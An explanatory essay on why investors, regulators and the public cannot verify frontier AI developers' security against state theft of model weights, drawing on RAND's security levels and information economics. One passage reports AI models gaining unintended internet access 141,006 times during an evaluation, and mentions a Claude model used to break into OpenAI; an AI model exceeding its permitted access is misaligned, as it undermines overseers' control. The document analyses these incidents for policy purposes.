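# Hidden security quality at frontier AI developers

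## What outsiders would have to know about a developer's security

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the time. Each guards the files that hold its trained models and has reason to expect that a state attacker (a national intelligence or military service, or a group working for one) will try to copy them. Outsiders, including the investors who fund these companies and the governments that write rules for them, cannot tell whether such an attempt would succeed. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a dealing knows something relevant that the other does not. If outsiders cannot tell strong protection from weak, a developer may gain as much from claiming security as from paying for it. How far that worry is justified depends on what there is to steal and what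 a theft would leave behind.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, and afterwards anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research institute RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the expensive computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and could run the stolen model for what RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

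Stealing a model's weights means copying them. The owner's file stays where it was, the service keeps running, and customers notice nothing. The copying leaves at most some traces in a log.

A developer also loses control over a stolen model, because it can't monitor how people use the copy or cut off their access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. In *Security* (2025), Thiergart considered this loss of control much worse than the loss of intellectual property. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on the highest level of protection. A stolen copy could also let a rival state make up years of technological disadvantage, but only while the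 model remains close to the frontier.

Copying a model's weights differs from distillation, which means training a different model on the original's outputs. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, said that China-based AI companies were distilling American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation produces an imitation and usually requires querying the developer's own service, where the developer can count the queries. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself and needs nothing more from the developer.

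### RAND's five security levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

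| Level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations that they can mount more than 100 times a year |
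| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states' best teams, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

RAND also listed measures for each level as a rough minimum. At SL3, authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying them hard, and an elite outside team with access to designs and code tries to break in. At SL5, the developer keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world, and maintains eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

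The security levels describe results, and the lists describe measures meant to achieve them. RAND found that experts closely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even SL5 is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. An outsider with a complete and honest inventory of a developer's defences would therefore still have to decide which experts to believe.

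### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, as when a shopper measures a bookshelf and looks at the finish, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. This distinction goes back to a 1970 article by Phillip Nelson, according to *Search good*, an entry in the online economics reference Subwiki. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient cannot tell whether the organ was diseased without paying for further expert advice.

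Protection against ordinary criminals is partly an experience good, meaning that its quality becomes apparent through use. Criminals attack constantly, and those who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they took, so several years without an incident are some evidence of competence. Outsiders have much less evidence about protection against state attackers.

### Why resistance to a state attacker is a credence good

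Serious attempts to breach a developer's security are rare. RAND describes operations of the highest class as infrequent even for the most advanced states, since each needs enormous resources and a dedicated team that tailors its research to the target. American spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites, with the whole world to choose targets from. A developer may go for years without facing a serious attempt, and in that time a weak defence does as well as a strong one. Thiergart expects the incentive to attack to grow as models become more capable, so attempts could become more common, but outsiders would not see the extra ones either.

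A successful attack may never become public, because an intelligence service that wants to keep using its access has good reason to stay quiet. RAND notes that most campaigns by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody without a security clearance can check that testimony, and it concerns targets in general, not AI developers specifically. RAND counts the size of the files as a help to the defender, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. But the developer would be the one to notice, and investors or the public would know only if someone told them.

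A year without news of a theft is therefore consistent with a developer that has excellent defences, one that no state tried to attack, and one whose weights a foreign intelligence service secretly copied. Such a year is only weak evidence of good security. Suppose that a serious attempt comes one year in ten, that it succeeds 80% of the time against a weakly secured developer and 10% of the time against a strongly secured one, and that one theft in five becomes public. In any given year, the weak developer then has a 1.6% chance of a publicly known theft (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) and the strong one a 0.2% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2). An observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer is strong or weak should, after one quiet year, put the chance that it is strong at 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.984), or about 50.4%. After ten quiet years the figure is still only about 53.5%, even though the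 weak developer is eight times as likely to lose its weights when a state attacks. With real values, quiet years could be more informative, especially if most thefts became public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, a record that is compatible with either kind of developer.

Past experience is also a poor guide to security. Tasting one tin of soup helps a shopper decide about the next because the two are much alike, but attackers study a defence and target its weakest points. RAND stresses that heavy spending against one kind of attack, such as malicious code, does not make up for a gap against another, such as a bribed employee. It also gives examples of states that developed new methods of attack years or even decades before others discovered them. A defence that held against last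 year's methods, along the routes attackers happened to try, may therefore fail against the next attempt.

Outsiders do occasionally get proof that a developer's security is weak. CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme. If the researchers had failed, that would not have shown that OpenAI could hold off a foreign intelligence service.

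### Hidden information and hidden action

Some of what outsiders lack is hidden information, meaning facts that the developer already has, such as the findings of its last penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) and its record of past intrusions. A willing developer could share these in an afternoon.

Hidden action, meaning what a developer does or neglects to do where outsiders can't observe it, is harder to deal with. It includes how quickly the developer installs fixes, how many people it gives access to the weights, and whether its security team can delay a product launch. No document can settle these questions for long, because the developer's conduct can change the day after someone signs it. Even a small lapse, such as leaving an extra copy of the weights somewhere, may have serious consequences. RAND warns that an otherwise comprehensive defence fails if a less secure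 copy exists elsewhere, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops. An engineer in a hurry can make such a copy, and no investor or regulator would see it happen.

Unlike a surgeon, who can find out whether an appendix was diseased after removing it, a developer may not know how its defences would fare against a state, or whether they have already failed. Bengio and colleagues note that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. Developers also don't always notice what happens on their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The route had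 been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, draws attention to a larger lapse at the same company, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic found out only in a later review, which events at OpenAI had prompted. Neither case involved a spy trying to hide. A developer could answer every question in good faith and still be wrong about whether a theft had occurred.

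### What each group of outsiders can see

When Thiergart spoke in 2025, no frontier developer's actual security level was public. She had dealt with these companies directly but could only estimate that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. Other outsiders have varying access to the facts.

A large private investor may question a developer's head of security and make its investment conditional on the answers, while someone who holds a few listed shares reads the company's filings. Neither can inspect the network. Better security may leave investors with less information, since RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, as well as vetting investors.

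Customers learn from using the service whether it is reliable, and larger customers can insist on security certificates and contract terms about their own data. But a model works just as well after its weights are stolen, so customers cannot tell from using it how well the developer protects the weights. Organisations that run a developer's model on their own premises are a partial exception, because they know how well they protect their own copy, though not how well the developer protects the others.

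Where the law allows, regulators can demand documents and question staff, but they still depend on what the developer knows and need their own experts to judge it. An intelligence agency in the same government may be better informed. If it watches a foreign intelligence service, it could learn of a theft before the developer does, but it might not be free to tell the regulator.

Rival developers probably understand the problem best. They run similar systems, face the same attackers and hire one another's staff, so they can recognise an implausible claim. But they cannot read each other's logs, and what a new recruit remembers of a former employer's defences is soon out of date.

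The public learns about developers' security from the developers' own documents and the press. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers that one of its security standards covers. The list includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but leaves out novel attack chains. Readers can see which attackers the standard is supposed to stop, but must rely on Anthropic's word that it stops them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for risk reports, with rules on redaction and external review. Thezvi read the 186-page August 2026 report and found a good deal in it that the company had no duty to reveal. Thezvi was somewhat reassured, assuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. The trust that can request an outside review of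 the report had not done so.

Outsiders can also learn about a developer's security from insiders who talk to journalists. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

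## The case that claims of security are rewarded and security is not

The most pessimistic view of developers' incentives is that strong security isn't worth paying for, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that has it from a rival that only claims to, and so give both the same credit. The argument goes back to "The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper about used cars.

### Akerlof's used-car market

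Akerlof (1970) argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* that a new car loses much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom because its owner soon learns whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), while a buyer can't tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low to persuade the owner of a good one to sell.

Anderson and Moore give a numerical example in *The Economics of Information Security*. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. The average car is worth $1,500, so buyers will offer about that much, but nobody with a good car will sell it at that price. The good cars disappear from the market, buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers who would pay $2,000 for a car they knew was good can no longer find one.

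The outcome is even worse in Akerlof's own example. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality of p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

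Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by an average, the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the one who supplied it. He thought that dishonest sellers drive honest ones out of business for the same reason, so the cost of dishonesty is more than what cheated buyers lose.

### From used cars to security products

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) applied this reasoning to security products. In his example, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 and 100 lemons worth $1,000, and the price drops from $2,000 to $1,000. He offered this as an explanation for a common complaint among security staff, that bad products drive out good ones even where vendors compete. Anderson and Moore's longer survey, *Information Security Economics*, gave the example of antivirus software. Users who can't tell a good product from a bad one might as well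 pay $10 as $20, so the maker of the better product can't recover what it spent on quality.

Besides buyers' ignorance, Anderson blamed the tendency of software markets to favour whoever gets established first. He considered it "perfectly rational" for a vendor in such a market to ship early and fix security several versions later. Frontier developers are also racing one another for customers. Anderson and Moore added that the market for security can be worse than a lemons market, because often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. A developer that has never faced a serious state attack is in much the same position.

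The closest thing to a test of these ideas came from cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the burden of proof was on the customer, and banks generally got away with insisting that their systems were secure. According to Anderson and Moore, British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics* that this had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, which means that people are careless when someone else protects them from the consequences. A comparison between countries can't exclude other causes, but British banks did profit from a claim of security that few customers could disprove.

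### Why the problem is mostly hidden action

A developer chooses how secure to be and can change its mind at any time, while the owner of a bad used car can do little to improve it. The market for frontier models therefore suffers more from sellers neglecting security, which nobody can observe, than from bad sellers driving out good ones. A developer that earns no credit for strong security can keep selling the same models and spend the money on something else, rather than leave the market as the owner of a good car does. Outsiders would notice if the good cars vanished from a town, but they would not notice a developer cutting back on security.

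Customers also have less at stake than car buyers. Someone who buys a lemon pays for the repairs, while a developer's customers get the same service after its model weights are stolen as before. Many of them would not pay extra for better protection of the weights even if they could inspect it. Most of the harm from a theft would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the potential harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden flaws in a model to exploit in wartime, which would not affect the company's peacetime profits.

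An externality can lead to underinvestment in safety even when customers can see how much a provider invests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one AI model to several competing firms. The firms know how much the provider has invested in safety when they bargain over fees, but the provider may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, because the fees don't give it the full value of its investment. The paper covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, rather than theft of model weights, so the result applies to weight security only by analogy. If the analogy holds, making security visible would remove only one cause of underinvestment.

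### When strong security pays

In a simple model, a developer chooses between weak and strong security for a given period. Strong security costs an extra amount C and brings a private benefit B, such as fewer losses to criminals and rivals, whether or not anyone else knows how secure the developer is. Outsiders' good opinion is worth V, in the form of cheaper capital, large contracts and lighter regulation. Since outsiders can't tell weak security from strong, the developer starts with V either way.

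It may lose some of that good opinion if the public finds out that its security is weak, for instance through a theft that comes to light or a leaked review. Let the chance of this be w for a weakly secured developer and s for a strongly secured one, and let P be the penalty. The expected results are:

- weak security: V − wP
- strong security: V − C + B − sP

Strong security is the better choice when the second line is larger than the first. V appears in both and cancels out, leaving C < B + (w − s)P. The difference w − s is the exposure gap, g, meaning how much likelier a weakly secured developer is than a strongly secured one to be publicly found wanting. The condition for investing is therefore:

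C < B + gP

The pessimistic view depends on V cancelling out. However highly investors value security, their good opinion gives a developer no reason to spend on security unless weak security makes the developer more likely to lose that opinion. A large V can make P large, since a developer with a good reputation has more to lose, but the penalty affects the decision only in proportion to g.

Suppose, for illustration, that strong security costs $1 billion, has no private benefit and comes with an exposure gap of 5 percentage points. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.05, or $20 billion. With a private benefit of $0.5 billion, reputation has to justify only the other half of the cost, and the threshold falls to $10 billion. The result depends heavily on the exposure gap:

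| Exposure gap | Penalty needed if B = 0 | Penalty needed if B = $0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 5 percentage points | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20 percentage points | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The costs, benefits and probabilities must all cover the same period. In the earlier example of quiet years, the gap was 1.4 points a year (1.6% minus 0.2%). If strong security costs $1 billion every year and has no private benefit, the penalty would have to exceed about $71 billion to justify it. If a single payment of $1 billion buys ten years of protection, the gap over the decade is about 13 points and a penalty of $8 billion is enough. Reputation therefore gives developers more reason to make lasting investments, such as a secure building, than to adopt measures that cost something every day.

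### How large the four quantities might be

The $1 billion is an invented figure, and the highest level of security, SL5, would cost far more. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that government and industry build them together. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes some of what the money would buy. Developers would keep the weights in enclaves, each within a single facility. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. These limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Some of this work must start years ahead because chip makers need that long to design new security features.

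Much of the burden of strong security is that it slows work down. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the slowdown matters more than the hiring and equipment, and notes that employees get annoyed even when a company asks them to use a work phone. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that security against states would slow safety research as well as capabilities research.

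A slowdown is most expensive when competitors don't slow down too. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily on its own puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose $0.6 billion of the $1 billion cost is business lost to faster rivals. A rule that slowed everyone equally would reduce the cost to $0.4 billion, and a private benefit of $0.5 billion would then justify the investment even without a reputational benefit. A developer might therefore sincerely support a requirement that it would never meet alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly concludes that companies are unlikely to move to SL4 or SL5 unless the government requires them and their competitors to do so, and helps them.

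The pessimistic case is weakest on the private benefit of security, because developers have good commercial reasons to protect what they own. Nevo accepts that these incentives are strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers. Commercial incentives alone could lead developers to pay for protection against criminals and dishonest employees.

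A developer weighing the extra cost and benefit of each security level is less likely to pay for those above SL3, which add protection mainly against states. A foreign government that used a stolen model for military planning would take no customers from the developer, though one that passed the model to a company in its own country might. *AI Security Priorities* describes each further layer of security as much more expensive than the last, while the benefits spread across society. Several contributors to that agenda have an interest in higher spending because they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who puts it forward.

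**Exposure gap.** A strongly secured developer loses its weights less often but is better at noticing when it has, while a weakly secured one may never find out. In the example of quiet years, if the weak developer monitors its systems poorly, perhaps only 5% of thefts from it become public, compared with half of those from the strong developer, which detects and reports them. The yearly chance of exposure is then 0.4% for the weak developer (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05) and 0.5% for the strong one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5). The exposure gap is negative, so the developer with better security is more likely to suffer reputational harm. These figures are also invented, and weak security can become known in ways other than theft, but the example shows that the gap is not necessarily positive.

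Measured share-price losses after breaches give some idea of how large the penalty for a breach is at ordinary companies. A developer pays for security now, while any penalty may come years later and fall on different managers. Brundage observes that an incident could destroy a company's reputation and slow it down badly, but that people treat this as a concern for later.

### Why an unchecked claim earns the same whether true or false

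A developer can also announce that its security is strong. If the announcement is free and nobody ever checks it, any credit it brings is the same for a developer that has spent $1 billion on security as for one that has spent nothing, so both will make it. Economists would not call such a claim a signal, because a signal conveys quality by being harder or more expensive for a low-quality party than for a high-quality one.

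Claims of security bring rewards only if some outsiders are credulous, silence looks suspicious, or a document satisfies a formal requirement. Otherwise, sensible outsiders would ignore the claims, because every developer has a reason to make them. A formal requirement could reward a claim if, for example, a customer's purchasing department asks for a written security policy but has nobody who could test whether the supplier follows it. The supplier may then win the contract by providing the document, whatever its actual practice.

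Claims that are easy to make may also attract the parties that most need them. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Edelman of companies that vouch for websites. It found that about 3% of all websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. The finding shows that a mark of quality can be worse than uninformative when the issuer checks too little. However, frontier developers are few and well known, so outsiders can watch them more closely than thousands of obscure websites.

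*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulated a lemons market for AI systems, argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flags inaccurate systems. But outsiders can measure accuracy with a benchmark, and users can learn about it by trying a system repeatedly. Neither method works for judging how well a developer would resist a foreign intelligence service.

A security claim is more informative if the developer could be harmed by making it falsely, which is more likely when the claim is specific. If a developer promises never to store model weights on laptops, employees can catch it breaking that promise, whereas a promise of "world-class security" is too vague to check in the same way. Developers with something to hide therefore have reason to prefer vague promises, distant dates and escape clauses. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices,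 criticised an Anthropic commitment to stronger future security on these grounds, arguing that without more of a plan it was no more credible than "trust us". The blog added that all the companies' safety policies explicitly allow for abandoning current plans.

Some of what developers publish suggests that strong security claims carry risks for them. When Nevo was writing, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 in version 2.0 of its safety framework for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures in its framework, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Bengio and colleagues also note that some developers have made no public security commitments. If companies were rewarded for strong claims and risked nothing by making them, all of these companies should have promised SL5. The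 most likely explanation is that they expect someone to hold them to a specific promise. If so, specific claims carry some information.

### Why effort moves to what outsiders can measure

Outsiders can see some security work, such as certificates, published policies and rewards for people who report bugs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed why rewarding this visible part can do harm. The paper analysed jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper also cites a case in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

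Suppose an employee divides her effort between two equally tiring tasks, and her employer can measure only the first. If the employer pays a bonus for the first task, even a small one draws her effort away from the second, where extra work earns her nothing. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the work she is willing to do without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for the same person's time.

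A developer's security team faces a similar choice. It can spend a month preparing for a certificate that investors will see, or hunting for stray copies of the weights and removing access that people no longer need. If outsiders reward only the certificate, the team will do less of the hidden work, and stronger pressure for visible security could leave the weights less safe than no pressure at all. The size of this effect depends on how much the two tasks overlap. A certificate that requires a list of everyone with access to the weights would also help the team remove unneeded access, so pressure to obtain it would be useful.

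Security as a whole competes with goals that outsiders can see much more easily, such as launch dates, benchmark scores and revenue. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage considers security even less well incentivised than safety at AI companies, at least at the standard they should be aiming for, though he says he can't do the comparison justice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest two remedies. A company can give the hard-to-measure work to people with no other duties, so that measurable tasks don't distract them. It can also restrict competing activities, for example by forbidding product launches until the security team agrees. A developer makes both decisions internally, so outsiders can't easily see whether it keeps to them.

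### What the pessimistic view predicts

If this view is right, thefts of weights would rarely become public, and developers with weak security would be only slightly more likely than those with strong security to have a theft exposed. When weak security did become public, investors would penalize it far too little to make strong security worth its cost. Published claims about security would be vague, and readers would learn little from them about what a developer actually does.

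Developers would also spend on security only as far as it benefited them. They would protect themselves fairly well against criminals and dishonest employees, then stop at around SL3 unless a government paid for more or required it of everyone. The *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 fits this pattern, although Anthropic disputed the report. The reported levels could also simply reflect the time it takes to build strong security. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that private investment could get developers to SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support.

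A change in the exposure gap would be a sharper test. If a new disclosure law or a demanding audit made weak security easier to discover, developers should respond by spending more on security, starting with whatever the law covers or the auditor examines. If they did not, that would suggest that reputation matters little even when outsiders can see more, or that cost and technical difficulty are the real obstacles.

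The strongest evidence against the view would be a developer that paid for protection well beyond its own commercial needs, let qualified outsiders check it, and then raised money or won contracts on better terms because of what they found. Good security alone would not refute the view, since a developer with enough to lose would invest in security even if nobody else knew.

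## The case that reputation and voluntary disclosure are enough

A more optimistic view is that markets can cope with hidden security quality without new laws. Frontier developers own what a thief would take, so they have a commercial reason to protect it. They also have plenty of money and technical expertise, and several have published security commitments that no law required. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, though they doubt it.

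The companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Meserole thought it faster to build on such channels than to create new institutions, and argued that established practices such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring can provide much of the security frontier AI needs. However, because the forum's channel is private, it may make every member safer without helping outsiders tell which is safest.

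Even if every developer is able and willing to protect its weights, outsiders may not reward the one that protects them best. But economists have found conditions under which outsiders would reward the best producer even though they can't inspect the product themselves.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may stay silent. If the seller stays silent, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so might as well give the exact number.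 Economists call this result unravelling.

In a hypothetical case, one developer has high security, one middling and one low. A developer gains $9 billion from cheaper capital and larger contracts if outsiders know its security is high, $5 billion if they know it is middling and $1 billion if they know it is low. Outsiders know that there is one of each but not which is which, and they can check anything a developer tells them.

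If all three stay silent, each gets the average, $5 billion. The high-security developer discloses its level because proving it brings $9 billion. Outsiders then value the remaining two at $3 billion each, the average of $5 billion and $1 billion, so the middling developer gains $2 billion by disclosing too. That leaves only the low-security developer, which gets $1 billion whether or not it discloses. Moving from low to high security would therefore earn a developer $8 billion, whereas outsiders' good opinion cancelled out of the earlier investment condition.

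Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. Milgrom's buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is bad. In both models, the result doesn't depend on repeat customers or a reputation to protect. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. He asked readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution", because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

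### What outsiders must be able to check

In Grossman's model, sellers make claims that a third party can easily verify after the sale, such as a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world doesn't qualify, because "best" is too vague and a patient might need years of medical training to follow the evidence. A developer's claim that only 40 employees can access its model weights is like the diamond seller's, while a claim that its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service is closer to the doctor's.

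Milgrom's buyers can also verify a salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows, so they notice when he holds something back. In a variation, buyers can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one reported. A developer that ran 20 security tests and published the best three results would therefore not mislead readers who knew there had been 20 tests. Readers who didn't know that couldn't distinguish this developer from one that ran only three tests and passed them all.

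Buyers may not know what to ask. Grossman conceded that a disclosure law can help in such cases. His example was a house, which can have so many defects that it is cheaper for the seller to reveal the known ones than to vouch for every part. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, so outsiders face a similar difficulty in knowing what to ask a developer. A developer's security, unlike the number of apples in a box, can also change after a truthful disclosure.

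Disclosure may also be expensive, if the developer has to pay for verification or reveal something that rivals or attackers can use. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides by Smith from Stanford University, presents the standard model of costly disclosure. Suppose that disclosure costs each of the three developers $3 billion. The high-security developer still does better by disclosing, which leaves it with $6 billion. If the other two stay silent, outsiders value each at $3 billion. The middling developer would have only $2 billion left after disclosing, so it stays silent. Outsiders can then infer from silence that a developer isn't the best, but not that it is the worst.

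### Why silence is safe when a firm may know nothing

Unravelling also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the managers have any information. Managers who have none can't prove it, so those with bad news can keep quiet and seem uninformed.

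To see how much this is worth, suppose that each developer is equally likely to have high, middling or low security, but knows its own level only with probability q. A developer that doesn't know its level has nothing to disclose, and outsiders would value it at the average, $5 billion, if they could be sure of its ignorance. A developer that knows its security is low also stays silent. A formula in Smith's slides then gives the value of silence, in billions of dollars:

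(q/3 × 1 + (1 − q) × 5) ÷ (q/3 + 1 − q)

| Chance that a developer knows its own level (q) | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion |
| 90% | $2 billion |
| 75% | $3 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |

If there is even a 10% chance that a developer doesn't know how good its security is, one that knows its security is poor gets twice as much by staying silent as it would if every developer were known to be informed. At a 50% chance, it gets $4 billion by staying silent and $1 billion by disclosing. Developers that know their security is middling or good still disclose, because disclosure gets them at least $5 billion. Those that don't know lose $1 billion, because outsiders suspect them of hiding something.

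Developers can safely hide bad news only while it is hard for them to find out their own level. At 50%, a developer that doesn't know its level could expect $6 billion on average from taking a test that outsiders trusted, since it would publish a high or middling result and withhold a low one ((9 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3). Staying silent without the test would bring it $4 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $2 billion for the test. As more developers took it, silence would look more suspicious and unravelling would resume. Dye's explanation therefore fits best where firms can't measure their own quality at any reasonable price.

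Bad news from another source can also prompt managers to disclose what they had withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, described managers who disclose information only after investors have independently learned something bad, to show that matters are not as bad as feared. This reveals that they had been withholding information. Leaks about AI developers could have a similar effect. After the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer that could prove it was above SL3 had a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's objections to the report cast doubt on the bad news but didn't give outsiders a better result to check.

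Penalizing sellers for withholding information may not make them disclose more. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), Dye added damages to the model, which a seller must pay to buyers if caught withholding information. Over a wide range of assumptions, higher damages led sellers to disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. This could matter if investors could sue a developer for hiding weak security. A fine paid to the government wouldn't raise the price this way, because buyers would receive none of it.

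### Reputation as a stream of future profit

Even if outsiders can't check a claim in advance, they may be able to punish a false one later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, customers pay more than the production cost for a product the seller says is high quality. A seller that delivers poor quality saves money in that period, but every customer then finds out and stops buying from it. Honesty is more profitable if the future profit the seller would lose, valued in today's money, exceeds the one-off gain from cheating.

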